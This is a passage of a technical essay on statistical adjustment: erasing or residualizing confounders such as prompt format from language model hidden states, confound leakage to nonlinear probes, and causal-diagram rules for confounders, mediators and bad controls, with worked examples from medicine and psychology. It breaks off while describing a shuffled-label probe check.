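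He and colleagues measured the damage erasure does under partial overlap, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They turned each X-ray into a vector with neural networks, then used LEACE to erase information about whether it showed a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They tested how well a linear probe could still detect collapsed lungs using AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a randomly chosen one without, where 0.5 is chance. In vectors from their main network, pre-trained on chest X-rays, the probe's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after erasure.

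To see why, suppose the probe's score averages 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, with or without a tube. The X-rays with tubes then average 0.88 and the others 0.11. Erasure makes these averages equal, so one way to keep the probe working is to lower the score of every X-ray with a tube by 0.77. A collapsed lung with a tube now scores 0.23, close to a healthy lung without one. This distortion appeared in the results of He and colleagues, where the probe detected treated collapsed lungs more easily than untreated ones before erasure, but much less easily afterwards. Its performance at detecting collapsed lungs among X-rays without tubes also fell, from 0.886 to 0.808.

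Their alternative removes the differences between X-rays with and without a tube within each diagnosis, but keeps the difference between diagnoses. The probe then lost 0.042 instead of 0.176. For prompts, this would mean removing the differences between formats within each reasoning type, which requires each type to occur in more than one format. It would also keep any format difference between the types, so a successful probe afterwards would not prove that the model reasons differently about them.

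### Mediated and residual effects

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, give a more general account of what residualization loses. Their main example is a network that predicts heavy drinking from brain scans. Age changes the brain and may also affect drinking in other ways, so the network can use signs of age in the scan as a shortcut. They assume that the contributions of the scan and of age add up:

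expected outcome = constant + f(scan) + g(age)

The aim is to estimate f, the contribution of the scan when age is held fixed. This contribution has two parts. The *mediated part* is the average of f(scan) among people of a given age, and the *residual part* is how far a person's f(scan) departs from that average. These definitions are statistical, and treating the mediated part as a causal effect of age would require further assumptions.

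A small example shows what happens to each part. Let Z be age and let U be everything about the brain that is unrelated to age, both with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A brain measurement X and a drinking score Y follow

X = Z + U

Y = X + 2Z

The true contribution of the brain is X, which consists of a mediated part Z and a residual part U. Half of X's variance comes from Z, so a network given only X will best estimate Z as X/2, and its prediction of X + 2Z will be X + 2(X/2) = 2X. This doubles the brain's contribution by including some of age's, an error econometricians call *omitted-variable bias*.

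Suppose a researcher now removes age by subtracting the part of the prediction that age explains. Among people of age Z, the prediction 2X averages 2Z, so what remains is

2X − 2Z = 2U

This is uncorrelated with age, but it has lost the mediated part Z, which belongs to the brain's contribution. The residual part is still twice its true size, because subtracting after training doesn't correct what the network learned. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that every method that makes predictions uncorrelated with age loses the mediated part. Adversarial training, which penalises a network for using age while it learns, avoids the doubling but generally still fails to recover the residual part, because the network can't always compute from the scan how much to remove.

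Pfeuffer and colleagues use the usual statistical solution and include age in the model as a *control variable*. A regression of Y on both X and Z finds the true coefficients, 1 and 2. A deep network could in principle estimate both contributions in a single training run, but it is flexible enough to absorb age's contribution into the scan's. They therefore train the network on one part of the data and freeze everything except its last layer. They refit that layer on another part, with age as an additional input and a ridge penalty, then swap the parts and average the results. To predict for a new person, they average the model's output over the ages in the training data.

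They tested the method on scans from the UK Biobank, a large health database. They resampled the scans so that age was misleadingly associated with heavy drinking in the training data but not in the test data.

| Method | AUC on age-balanced test data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained on balanced data | 0.702 |
| Ordinary network, trained on misleading data | 0.614 |
| Residualized features, last layer refitted | 0.624 |
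| LEACE, last layer refitted | 0.642 |
| Last layer refitted on groups balanced by age | 0.672 |
| Age as a control variable, data split in three | 0.686 |

The control variable recovered about four fifths of the performance lost to the misleading data, compared with about a third for LEACE and a ninth for residualization. Splitting the data mattered a great deal, because the AUC was only 0.635 when the same scans were used both to train the network and to refit the last layer.

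Pfeuffer and colleagues derive a bound on the squared error in f that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the highest correlation between anything computable from the scan and anything computable from age. The factor is about 5 when ρ is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.99. When ρ is 1, no amount of data can separate the two contributions. This limit matters for prompts because hidden states often reveal exactly whether a prompt has answer options, whereas brain scans reveal age imperfectly. When hidden states reveal the format exactly, the network doesn't have to guess, so the doubling disappears and subtraction yields the correct residual part. But the mediated part is still lost, and adding format as a control variable can't recover it.

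### What nonlinear probes can still find

Subtracting averages does not make the hidden states independent of format. For instance, the hidden states might vary more across prompts with options than across prompts without them, and a nonlinear probe could detect that difference even if the averages were equal.

Residualization can also add new traces of format. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and averages 0.3 in source A and 0.6 in source B. If the sources are equally common, the best guess of the source from this feature is right 65% of the time. Subtracting each source's average makes the feature −0.3 or 0.7 in source A and −0.6 or 0.4 in source B. Both sources now average zero, so a linear probe fails. But each of the four values occurs in only one source, so a *decision tree*, which classifies by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, can separate the sources perfectly with three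 thresholds.

In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed that this happens with real data. As a stress test, they residualized features on the label they wanted to predict. They thought a confounder identical to the label was unlikely in practice, but source was identical to the label in Qwen3-14B's three benchmarks. When the task was to predict which bank customers would open a savings deposit, residualization raised a small decision tree's AUC from 0.75 to 0.98. The features had barely changed, with a typical correlation of 0.99 between the old and new versions.

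Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the customers before subtracting, to rule out that residualization had uncovered a real signal. Shuffling destroyed any relation to the label, and the tree's AUC was 0.48 without residualization but 0.99 with it. Across ten standard datasets, random forests (large collections of decision trees) and small neural networks each improved in seven, while logistic regression, a linear method, got worse. Weaker confounders also caused apparent leakage in five of the ten datasets. The shuffling test is useful but can miss leakage that depends on how a feature and the confounder vary together.

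Leakage also appears in studies that weren't designed to look for it. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* found that predictions of a cognitive test score improved slightly after sex, age and education were removed, and attributed this to leakage. In the chest X-ray study, residualizing on the tube helped a small neural network detect the tube within each diagnosis, raising its AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the original vectors. EleutherAI warns against training deep networks on residualized data for the same reason. In its preliminary experiments, new networks often became better at detecting the erased variable. LEACE avoids this problem because it applies the same rule to every hidden state, so it can't add information about format.

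*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) describes the problem in models of molecules. Steier removed information about which elements a molecule contains to see what the model encodes about its shape. As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on the elements, from the residuals. Boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, achieved an R² (the share of variance predicted) of between 0.68 and 0.95, although the residuals should have contained nothing relevant. Steier therefore recommends using only linear probes on residuals. This avoids the inflated scores, but linear probes are guaranteed to fail when format and label coincide. A nonlinear probe might well score highly on the Qwen3-14B residuals, but its score would be no better evidence about reasoning than the linear probe's failure.

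### Why accuracy can fall below chance

Most researchers, like Sahoo and colleagues, test probes by cross-validation, with a separate probe for each part, or fold, of the data. If they fit the residualization to all the data before splitting it, the probes' accuracy can fall below chance.

Suppose that source and label coincide and that a class has 250 prompts, 200 for training and 50 for testing. Subtracting the average over all 250 makes the class's residuals add up to zero. If the 200 training residuals average 0.01 in some direction, the 50 test residuals must average −0.04 in that direction. Any small difference the probe learns from the training prompts is therefore reversed in the test prompts.

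Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found this effect when predicting people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Fitting the regression to the whole dataset produced accuracies that were too low, and in some realistic simulations significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they fitted the regression to the training data within each fold and applied it unchanged to the test data. Di Cicco used the same procedure with Qwen3-4B, and *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* uses it with brain activity. Steier compared both procedures on molecules. Fitting within folds raised R² by 0.04 on average but didn't change the ranking of the models.

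A general check can expose both inflated and below-chance results. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The same analysis approach*, recommend repeating the complete analysis on simulated data, control data and the variables of the experimental design. For a study of format, a researcher could replace the hidden states with random numbers, keep the real labels and format variables, and repeat every step. Random numbers contain no information about reasoning, so a score reliably above or below chance must come from the analysis itself.

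## How do causal diagrams decide which variables to adjust for?

A researcher can residualize on any variable, or *adjust* for it in another way, such as adding it to a regression or comparing only people who share the same value of it. The arithmetic is the same whether or not adjusting makes sense. Whether adjustment removes a misleading association or part of a real effect depends on what causes what. A causal diagram shows a researcher's assumptions about causes, and a few rules then determine which variables to adjust for. Epidemiologists and social scientists use these rules mostly to estimate the effect of one variable, the exposure, on another, the outcome.

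### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The arrows can't form a loop, so no variable causes itself. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption, because it means that one variable has no direct effect at all on the other. Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009), in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies*, add that a diagram has to include every common cause of any two of its variables, even unmeasured ones.

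A *path* is a route from one variable to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. A path creates an association between the variables at its ends if it is open, but not if it is blocked.

In a *chain*, A → B → C, A affects C through B. For example, a woman's weight before pregnancy may affect the level of certain fats in her blood, which may affect her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. This path is open, but comparing only women with the same level of those fats blocks it.

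In a *fork*, A ← B → C, B is a common cause of A and C. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) examines the prices and sales ranks of 9,212 toy cars on Amazon. Price and sales were almost unrelated, although higher prices should reduce sales. One possible reason is that a famous brand or television character both increases demand and lets the seller charge more. Comparing only cars of the same brand would block the path through brand.

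In a *collider*, A → B ← C, B is a common effect, and the path is blocked until someone adjusts for B. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have gallstones and, independently, 100 have asthma, so 10 have both. A hospital admits all 190 people with either condition. Of the 100 patients with gallstones, 10 have asthma. The other 90 patients all have asthma, because the hospital admitted them without gallstones. Anyone who studied only the patients would conclude that gallstones protect against asthma.

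Collider bias is harder to spot in real data. Several studies found that mothers who smoked more had a lower risk of pre-eclampsia. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) attributes this partly to adjusting for the week of delivery. Smoking and placental problems can both lead to early delivery. Among women who deliver early, the non-smokers are therefore more likely to have placental problems, which also increase the risk of pre-eclampsia.

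These cases combine into one rule. A *descendant* of a variable is anything it affects, directly or through other variables. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains

- a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or
- a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z.

If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are *d-separated* given Z. The diagram then implies that the two variables are statistically independent among cases with the same values of Z.

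### The back-door criterion

The association between an exposure X and an outcome Y reflects every open path between them. Only the paths on which all arrows point from X towards Y carry an effect of X. A path that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← C → Y, is called a *back-door path*, and it produces confounding when it is open. According to the back-door criterion of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, adjusting for a set Z is enough to estimate the total effect of X on Y if

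1. Z contains no descendant of X, and
2. Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

Write Y(x) for the outcome a person would have if someone set X to x. When Z meets the criterion, the average of Y(x) is

E[Y(x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, Z = z] P(Z = z), summed over the values z

Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to severe cases:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Share given the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
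|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 50% | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Overall, 58% of the patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 72% of those who didn't, so the drug looks harmful. The formula instead gives mild and severe cases equal weight, because the two are equally common in the population. The resulting recovery rates are 70% with the drug and 60% without it, a benefit of 10 percentage points.

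The misleading comparison splits exactly into an effect and a bias, using an identity that Detommaso, Brückner and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments*, extend to exposures measured on a continuous scale:

E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1] + (E[Y(0) | X = 1] − E[Y(0) | X = 0])

The term before the plus sign is the drug's effect on the people who took it, which is 10 points. The term in brackets compares how the two groups would have done without the drug. Because the group that took it was sicker, 48% of its members would have recovered, compared with 72% of the others. The bias is therefore −24 points, and 10 − 24 = −14.

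### The adjustment criterion and its forbidden set

The back-door criterion excludes some harmless variables. If the drug sometimes causes a rash that doesn't affect recovery, the criterion rules out adjusting for the rash because it is a descendant of the exposure. But Schisterman and colleagues show that adjusting for such a variable doesn't bias the estimate, although it may make it less precise.

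In 2010 Ilya Shpitser, Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins published a more general rule, the *adjustment criterion*. A set Z is valid if

1. Z contains nothing from the *forbidden set*, which consists of every variable after X on a causal path from X to Y, together with all descendants of those variables, and
2. Z blocks every non-causal path from X to Y.

The forbidden set therefore contains the mediators, anything they affect, the outcome and anything the outcome affects. The rule is also complete, meaning that adjusting for any set of variables that fails it will give the wrong total effect for some data consistent with the diagram.

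Many researchers use a simpler rule and never adjust for anything measured after the exposure. This usually keeps mediators out, but it can also exclude variables that would help reduce confounding. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (2024) describes a hypothetical study of whether curiosity affects how far people get in education, in which an unmeasured genetic factor influences both. If the same factor also influences hair pigment, grey hair is correlated with it. Adjusting for grey hair could therefore remove some of the confounding, even though people go grey long after they leave school.

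### Overlap

A set of variables can satisfy either criterion and still be useless. Suppose the doctors give the drug to every severe patient and to no mild one. Severity still blocks the back-door path, but the formula now requires the recovery rate of severe patients who did not take the drug, and there are none. The missing condition is *overlap*, also called positivity:

P(X = x | Z = z) > 0 for every exposure x under comparison and every z that occurs

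According to Schomaker, overlap can fail either because a combination is impossible by definition or because it is possible but absent, or nearly absent, from the sample. A larger sample can help only if the combination is possible. If severity is a score instead of a yes-or-no variable, a regression may still produce an estimate by extending the trend among mild patients to severe ones. That estimate depends on the assumed shape of the trend, which can't be checked because the data contain no patients with the missing combination.

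### Total, direct and indirect effects

Researchers must avoid adjusting for mediators only when the estimand is the total effect. They may instead want to know how much of an effect passes through a particular mediator M. To define this, let M(x) be the value M would take if someone set X to x, and let Y(x, m) be the outcome if someone set X to x and M to m.

Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, illustrate the definitions with an experiment on unemployed people in the United States. Researchers randomly assigned 1,249 of them to job-search workshops and the other 552 to receive a booklet of tips. The outcome was depressive symptoms, and one possible mediator was finding work.

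Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the booklet group would find work, and 60% of the workshop group. Among people without work, 30% are depressed whichever group they are in. Among people who find work, 20% are depressed after the booklet and 10% after the workshop. If nothing else confounds these figures, the rates of depression are

- booklet: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%
- workshop: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%
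- workshop, but with the booklet group's employment: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%

| Effect | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] | 18 − 26 = −8 points |
| Controlled direct effect at m | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] | 0 without work, −10 with work |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] | 22 − 26 = −4 points |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] | 18 − 22 = −4 points |

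The controlled direct effect is the effect the workshop would have if everyone had the same employment status, so it can differ depending on which status that is. The natural direct effect is the effect the workshop would have if each person kept the status they would have had after the booklet. The natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect, so researchers use them to answer "how much of the effect goes through M?"

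Natural effects depend on an assumption that no study of people can check. The quantity Y(1, M(0)) describes someone who attends the workshop but has the employment status they would have had without it, and nobody is ever in that position. The calculation of 22% assumes that people's employment status after the booklet is unrelated to how they would respond to the workshop at a given status. Steen and Vansteelandt call this *cross-world independence*. (With a language model the difficulty is smaller, since a researcher can run it twice on the same prompt.)

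Direct effects also require more adjustment than total effects. Random assignment removes confounding between the workshop and depression, but not between employment and depression. Self-confidence, for instance, may help people find work and also improve their mood. If the workshop also raises self-confidence, researchers generally can't identify the natural effects through employment from the data, even if they measure self-confidence perfectly. The overlap requirement is also stricter. Hayes, Fredrickson and Levin (2022), in *Estimating network-mediated causal effects via principal components network regression*, require every value of the mediator to be possible at every level of the exposure.

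### Overadjustment and bad controls

Schisterman and colleagues define overadjustment as adjusting for a mediator or an effect of a mediator. They distinguish the resulting bias from *unnecessary adjustment*, which leaves the expected estimate unchanged but may affect its precision. A larger sample can make up for lost precision but does not reduce overadjustment bias.

Their main example uses about 10 million births in the United States. Babies whose mothers smoked before pregnancy were 2.49 times as likely to die within 28 days of birth as other babies. When the researchers compared only babies of similar birth weight, the ratio fell to 2.03. This adjustment may have removed part of the harm, because smoking slows the growth of the fetus and birth weight is a rough measure of that growth. Many researchers would instead take the drop as a sign that birth weight was a confounder. Neither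 ratio is a clean estimate of smoking's total effect, because mothers who smoke also differ from other mothers in ways besides smoking.

Adjusting for an imperfect measure of a mediator removes only part of the effect. Suppose the whole effect passes through an unmeasured mediator, all relationships are linear, and each variable has random variation of variance 1. If a one-unit increase in the mediator raises its measured proxy by b units, then

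adjusted estimate = total effect / (1 + b²)

Half the effect remains when b is 1, and a tenth when b is 3. The formula applies to adjusting for a variable that a mediator affects. Adjusting for another cause of the mediator, such as diet in the blood fats example, doesn't introduce this bias.

Overadjustment can make an effect look smaller or larger, or reverse its direction. Researchers often assume that the effect will look smaller, and Schisterman and colleagues describe this as the typical result. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, show that the other two results can also occur. In their simulated data, education lowers the risk of breast cancer by reducing smoking but raises it in other ways. The total effect is an increase of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking removes the protective path and leaves an increase of 13 points. If the protective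 path had been stronger than the others, the total effect would have been protective, and adjusting for smoking would have made it look harmful.

Researchers can easily mistake a mediator for a confounder when their field usually treats it as one. Hayes and colleagues discuss a secondary school in Glasgow where girls smoked more than boys. Friends tended to be of the same sex, and groups of friends tended either to smoke or to abstain. A teenager's sex influences which group they join, so friend group is a mediator here, although researchers who study social networks usually adjust for it as a confounder. Hayes and colleagues estimate that most of the difference in smoking between girls and boys arose through friend groups. Adjusting for those groups would have hidden that part of the difference.

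Carlos Cinelli, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl use the broader term *bad control* for a variable that creates a gap between a regression coefficient and the effect it is supposed to represent. Mediators are bad controls for total effects, but so are colliders and several other variables:

| Variable | Position | What adjusting does to an estimate of the total effect of X |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | X ← C → Y | Removes bias |
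| Mediator | X → M → Y | Removes the part of the effect that passes through M |
| Effect of a mediator | M → D | Removes some of that part |
| Collider | X → C ← Y | Creates a false association |
| Effect of the outcome | Y → D | Usually biases the estimate |
| Effect of the exposure only | X → D | No bias, but may reduce precision |
| Cause of the exposure only | C → X | No bias by itself, but worsens bias from unmeasured confounders |
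| Cause of the outcome only | C → Y | No bias, and often better precision in a linear model |

Researchers check for bad controls less routinely than for confounding. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* examined 84 reviews on health inequalities. In their formal quality assessments, 45 reviews covered confounding but only two covered overadjustment. Only two reviews drew causal diagrams.

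### When both choices are wrong

Sometimes no set of measured variables is valid for adjustment. *To adjust or not to adjust?* (Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling, 2021) gives an example in which X affects Y only through M. A one-unit increase in X raises M by 0.4, and a one-unit increase in M raises Y by 0.7, so the total effect of X on Y is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. An unmeasured variable, U, affects X, M and Y with a coefficient of 0.3 for each. Another unmeasured variable, V, affects M and Y with a coefficient of 0.2 for each.

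| Analysis | Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Leave M out | 0.42 | +0.14 |
| Adjust for M | 0.03 | −0.25 |

Leaving M out keeps the back-door paths X ← U → Y and X ← U → M → Y open, so the estimate is too high. Adjusting for M blocks the path through both U and M, but it also blocks the only path that carries the effect and opens a collider path, X → M ← V → Y. A researcher who adjusted for M would conclude that X does almost nothing. Measuring U and adjusting for it alone would give the correct answer, and so would assigning X at random.

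When neither is possible, whether adjusting reduces bias depends on the strengths of the arrows. Groenwold and colleagues consider a study of blood sugar and blood pressure that adjusted for body mass index, which was measured two months after blood sugar. Blood sugar could have affected this measurement, but it also reflects earlier body mass, which is a confounder. They tried 100,000 combinations of plausible arrow strengths, and adjusting gave less bias than not adjusting in 82.7% of them. This supports the study's decision to adjust, provided the ranges they chose were realistic.

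The same dilemma can arise with a variable that comes before the exposure. Another example in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* concerns whether attending religious services makes people give more to charity. Loyalty affects both, so leaving it out causes confounding. But loyalty is also a collider between unmeasured causes, one of which is wealth, so adjusting for it opens a new path. The paper suggests also adjusting for a proxy for wealth, such as neighbourhood deprivation.

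### Two diagrams with the same correlations

The criteria assume the diagram is correct, but we often can't tell from the data which diagram is right, even with just three variables. Let T be how much a runner trains, F the runner's fitness and S the runner's speed, each standardized to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

In graph 1, training makes runners fitter:

F = 0.8T + noise

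S = 0.9F + 0.1T + noise

In graph 2, fitter runners choose to train more, and the equation for speed is unchanged:

T = 0.8F + noise

S = 0.9F + 0.1T + noise

The graphs differ only in the direction of the arrow between T and F. In a linear model with standardized variables, the correlation between two variables is the sum, over the open paths between them, of the products of the coefficients along each path. Both graphs therefore give

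corr(T, F) = 0.8

corr(F, S) = 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.98

corr(T, S) = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82

A regression of speed on training alone has a coefficient of 0.82 in both graphs. When the regression also includes fitness, the coefficient of training is

(0.82 − 0.8 × 0.98) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.036 / 0.36 = 0.1

In both graphs, adjustment removes 0.72, which is the product 0.8 × 0.9. In graph 1, this amount comes from the chain T → F → S and is a real benefit of training. In graph 2, it comes from the fork T ← F → S and is confounding.

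| | Graph 1 (T → F) | Graph 2 (F → T) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of T without adjustment | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Coefficient of T adjusted for F | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total effect of T on S | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Role of F | Mediator | Confounder |
| What the adjusted coefficient measures | Direct effect of T | Total effect of T |

If the variables are normally distributed, the data contain nothing about their relationships beyond these correlations, so a larger sample wouldn't help distinguish the two graphs. A test based on d-separation wouldn't help either, because both graphs have an arrow between every pair of variables and so imply no independence. An unmeasured common cause of training and fitness, such as belonging to a running club, could also produce these correlations, and the total effect of training would then be 0.1, as in graph 2.

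An experiment would distinguish the two graphs. If a coach assigned training at random, one extra standard deviation of training would raise speed by 0.82 in graph 1 and by 0.1 in graph 2. Knowledge from outside the data can also help. For example, fitness measured before the training began can't be a result of that training.

The example also shows why two questions may need separate regressions. In graph 1, training confounds the effect of fitness on speed, so regressing speed on both variables gives the correct total effect of fitness, 0.9, but only the direct effect of training. For this reason, *The curse of dimensionality*, on the causes of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, recommends a separate regression for each exposure when one affects another. Smit and colleagues cite a review in which about seven in ten studies of several risk factors adjusted each factor for all the others.

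### Groups that differ by nature

Psychologists argued about this problem long before causal diagrams became common. They usually used analysis of covariance, which compares groups' average outcomes after a regression adjusts for another variable, the covariate. Miller and Chapman (2001), in *Misunderstanding Analysis of Covariance*, explain that statisticians designed it to reduce noise in experiments with random assignment. Many psychologists instead used it to "equalize" groups that already differed, such as patients with different diagnoses. Miller and Chapman repeat an earlier joke that adjusting for air pressure makes the Himalayas and the Catskills equally high.

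The psychometrician Frederic Lord warned in *Statistical Adjustments When Comparing Preexisting Groups* (1968) that covariance analysis usually doesn't provide the right adjustment for preexisting groups. In his best-known example, boys and girls eat the same diet for a school year, and neither group's average weight changes. Suppose the boys average 70 kg and the girls 60 kg, and that a child who starts 1 kg above their group's average tends to finish 0.5 kg above it. A boy who starts at 65 kg will then finish at 67.5 kg on average, and a girl who starts at 65 kg will finish at 62.5 kg. Covariance analysis therefore finds a 5 kg difference between boys and girls with the same starting weight, even though neither group's average changed. Starting weight is a mediator between sex and final weight, so the 5 kg is at most a direct effect of sex and doesn't show that the diet affected boys and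 girls differently.

In 1970 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl objected that researchers who controlled for "nuisance" variables such as social class were assuming an answer to a causal question. Social class may influence mental health, but mental illness, or whatever causes it, may also influence social class. The two graphs for runners show the same ambiguity.

Miller and Chapman hold that covariance analysis is generally invalid when groups differ on the covariate for any reason other than chance, which is a stricter conclusion than the diagrams support. In the drug example, adjusting for severity was correct even though the treated patients were sicker than the others. Miller and Chapman discuss a more lenient rule, which allows adjustment if group membership could not have caused the difference, but reject it as a general principle. The back-door criterion is closer to that rule,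 although it also requires the covariates to block every back-door path.

Their argument is stronger when the covariate is part of what defines the groups. They ask what it would mean to compare the basketball skills of third and fourth graders "controlling for" age. Very few third graders are as old as a typical fourth grader, and those few may be unusual in other ways. Depression is a harder case because many depressed people are also anxious, and researchers sometimes subtract anxiety to try to isolate depression. If anxiety merely accompanies depression because both are more common in severely ill patients, the subtraction may work. But if the negative mood they share is central to depression, what remains no longer measures depression. A causal diagram can't settle which view is right, because drawing separate nodes for depression and anxiety already assumes that one can vary without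 the other.

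## Is format a confounder, a mediator or the cause being studied?

Format can be any of the three, depending on how people wrote the prompts and what the researcher wants to claim about the model. Subtracting format from the same hidden states can therefore be a sound correction for one claim and overadjustment for another.

### Diagrams for a probing study

A study like the one on Qwen3-14B involves dataset source, reasoning type, format, the hidden state at the prompt's last token, the strategy the model then follows, the length of its response and whether the answer is correct. It also involves content, meaning a task's subject, vocabulary and difficulty. A plausible diagram has these arrows:

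- source → reasoning type, format, content
- reasoning type, format, content → hidden state
- hidden state → strategy
- reasoning type, format, content → strategy
- strategy → response length, correctness
- format, content → correctness

The fourth line is there because the prompt can also affect the response without passing through the recorded state, which is the state at the last token. While the model writes, attention lets each new token draw on every token of the prompt, so a list of answer options can influence the response directly.

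In this diagram, reasoning type and format are associated only because the benchmark determines both. But benchmark authors often pick a format to suit the reasoning type. It is hard to set an αNLI task, for example, without printing the two hypotheses. A second diagram therefore adds an arrow from reasoning type to format, which makes format a mediator.

Suppose that 90% of abductive prompts and 30% of deductive prompts have answer options. A model works by elimination on 80% of the prompts with options and on 10% of those without, and reasoning type makes no further difference. The rates of elimination are

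- abductive: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%
- deductive: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%

The gap is 42 percentage points overall and zero among prompts with the same format. If the choice of format had nothing to do with reasoning type, the gap is due to confounding and the true effect is zero. If the abductive tasks list options because they are abductive, the 42 points are the total effect of reasoning type. As in the runners example, the data are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which is correct.

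### Four claims about the same hidden states

Researchers rarely say which quantity they are trying to estimate. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the method supports. A probe measures decodability, which is an association. The effect of altering the decoded information on the model's output is a different quantity and needs different evidence.

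| Claim | Role of format | What to do with format | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reasoning type is decodable beyond format | Travels with reasoning type | Adjust for it | Overlap between types and formats |
| B. Reasoning type changes strategy, by any route | May be a mediator | Don't adjust if it follows from reasoning type | No confounding by subject or difficulty |
| C. The model has distinct strategy states, whatever triggers them | A cause of the state | Don't subtract it | Labels from observed strategy, not source |
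| D. A hidden state drives behaviour | May be a common cause of state and behaviour | Hold it fixed | Control of other common causes, or an intervention |

### Decoding reasoning type beyond format

Claim A is that hidden states differ between reasoning types beyond what format explains, so testing it requires adjusting for format by comparing prompts that share the same one. Whether format also affects strategy doesn't matter here, because the claim isn't about strategy. The main obstacle is a lack of overlap in format between the reasoning types.

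Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, study the same obstacle in research on how a property of a text, such as the sentiment of a review, affects its readers. In their diagram, both the property and the confounders are functions of the words, just as reasoning type and format are functions of a prompt. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when predicting the property from the variables used for adjustment. They prove that

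share of texts with a predicted probability between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

If a classifier can predict from a prompt's format whether it is deductive, with 1% error, then at most 10% of prompts (0.01/0.1) have a format that makes their probability of being deductive between 10% and 90%. Nearly all the others share their format with few prompts of another type. If the error is zero, deductive prompts never share a format with other types.

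A richer description of format can remove overlap between reasoning types, even if every type occurs in every format. For example, a vector computed from a prompt's whole text will reflect its format, but also phrases such as "which hypothesis best explains", which reveal the reasoning type. Neubrander and colleagues propose masking the words that define the property before computing the vector, which improved overlap and reduced bias in their simulations. For prompts, this would mean describing the template and layout with the task's own wording blanked out.

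They also consider using LEACE to erase the property from the vector, but call removing all of that signal "the wrong target". A confounder predicts the property by definition, so erasing everything that predicts the property also erases information about the confounder. Conversely, erasing format from hidden states also erases information about the property, as happened with the chest X-rays.

### The effect of reasoning type on strategy

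Claim B concerns a total effect. Neubrander and colleagues distinguish the effect of assigning a label to a text, which may change other things about the text, from the effect of changing one property while everything else stays the same. For prompts, the first is the effect of asking an author for an abductive task instead of a deductive one and letting the author use whatever format seems natural. The second is the effect of rewriting the task with the format held constant. "By any route" refers to the first. In the example where authors print options because a task is abductive, adjusting for format would give an estimate of zero when the true effect is 42 points.

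A raw comparison between benchmarks can still be biased if format is left alone, because source also affects subject and difficulty, which may affect strategy. This leaves the path reasoning type ← source → content → strategy open. Blocking it requires comparable subjects and levels of difficulty for every reasoning type. The three benchmarks used for Qwen3-14B don't provide this, so neither the raw nor the adjusted comparison estimates the total effect of reasoning type.

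### Strategy states, whatever triggers them

Claim C doesn't depend on why the model enters a state. If answer options put the model into a state in which it goes on to eliminate them, format helps explain that state, and subtracting what format predicts removes evidence for the claim.

The label also has to change, because a label taken from the benchmark is the same for every prompt in it and so can't show which strategy the model used on a particular one. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) starts from the fact that a model can solve the same problem in several distinct ways. It splits the model's behaviour into a router, which gives the probability of each strategy for a prompt, and a generator, which produces a response given the prompt and the strategy.

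*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* shows how to take labels from behaviour instead. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to find strings of digits that a given function turns into a given output. The model sometimes works backwards from the output (derivation) and sometimes guesses whole strings and checks them (enumeration). Another language model labelled each trace, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 96 of 100 traces. In one version of the model, derivation made up 85% of traces on problems like those in training but less than half on three harder sets, although the task format was the same. Labelling traces by benchmark would therefore have grouped the two strategies together.

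The researchers then trained probes to predict the strategy from the hidden state just before the model began its reasoning. To find out how well a probe could do merely by recognising the problem, they shuffled the strategy labels and trained it again:

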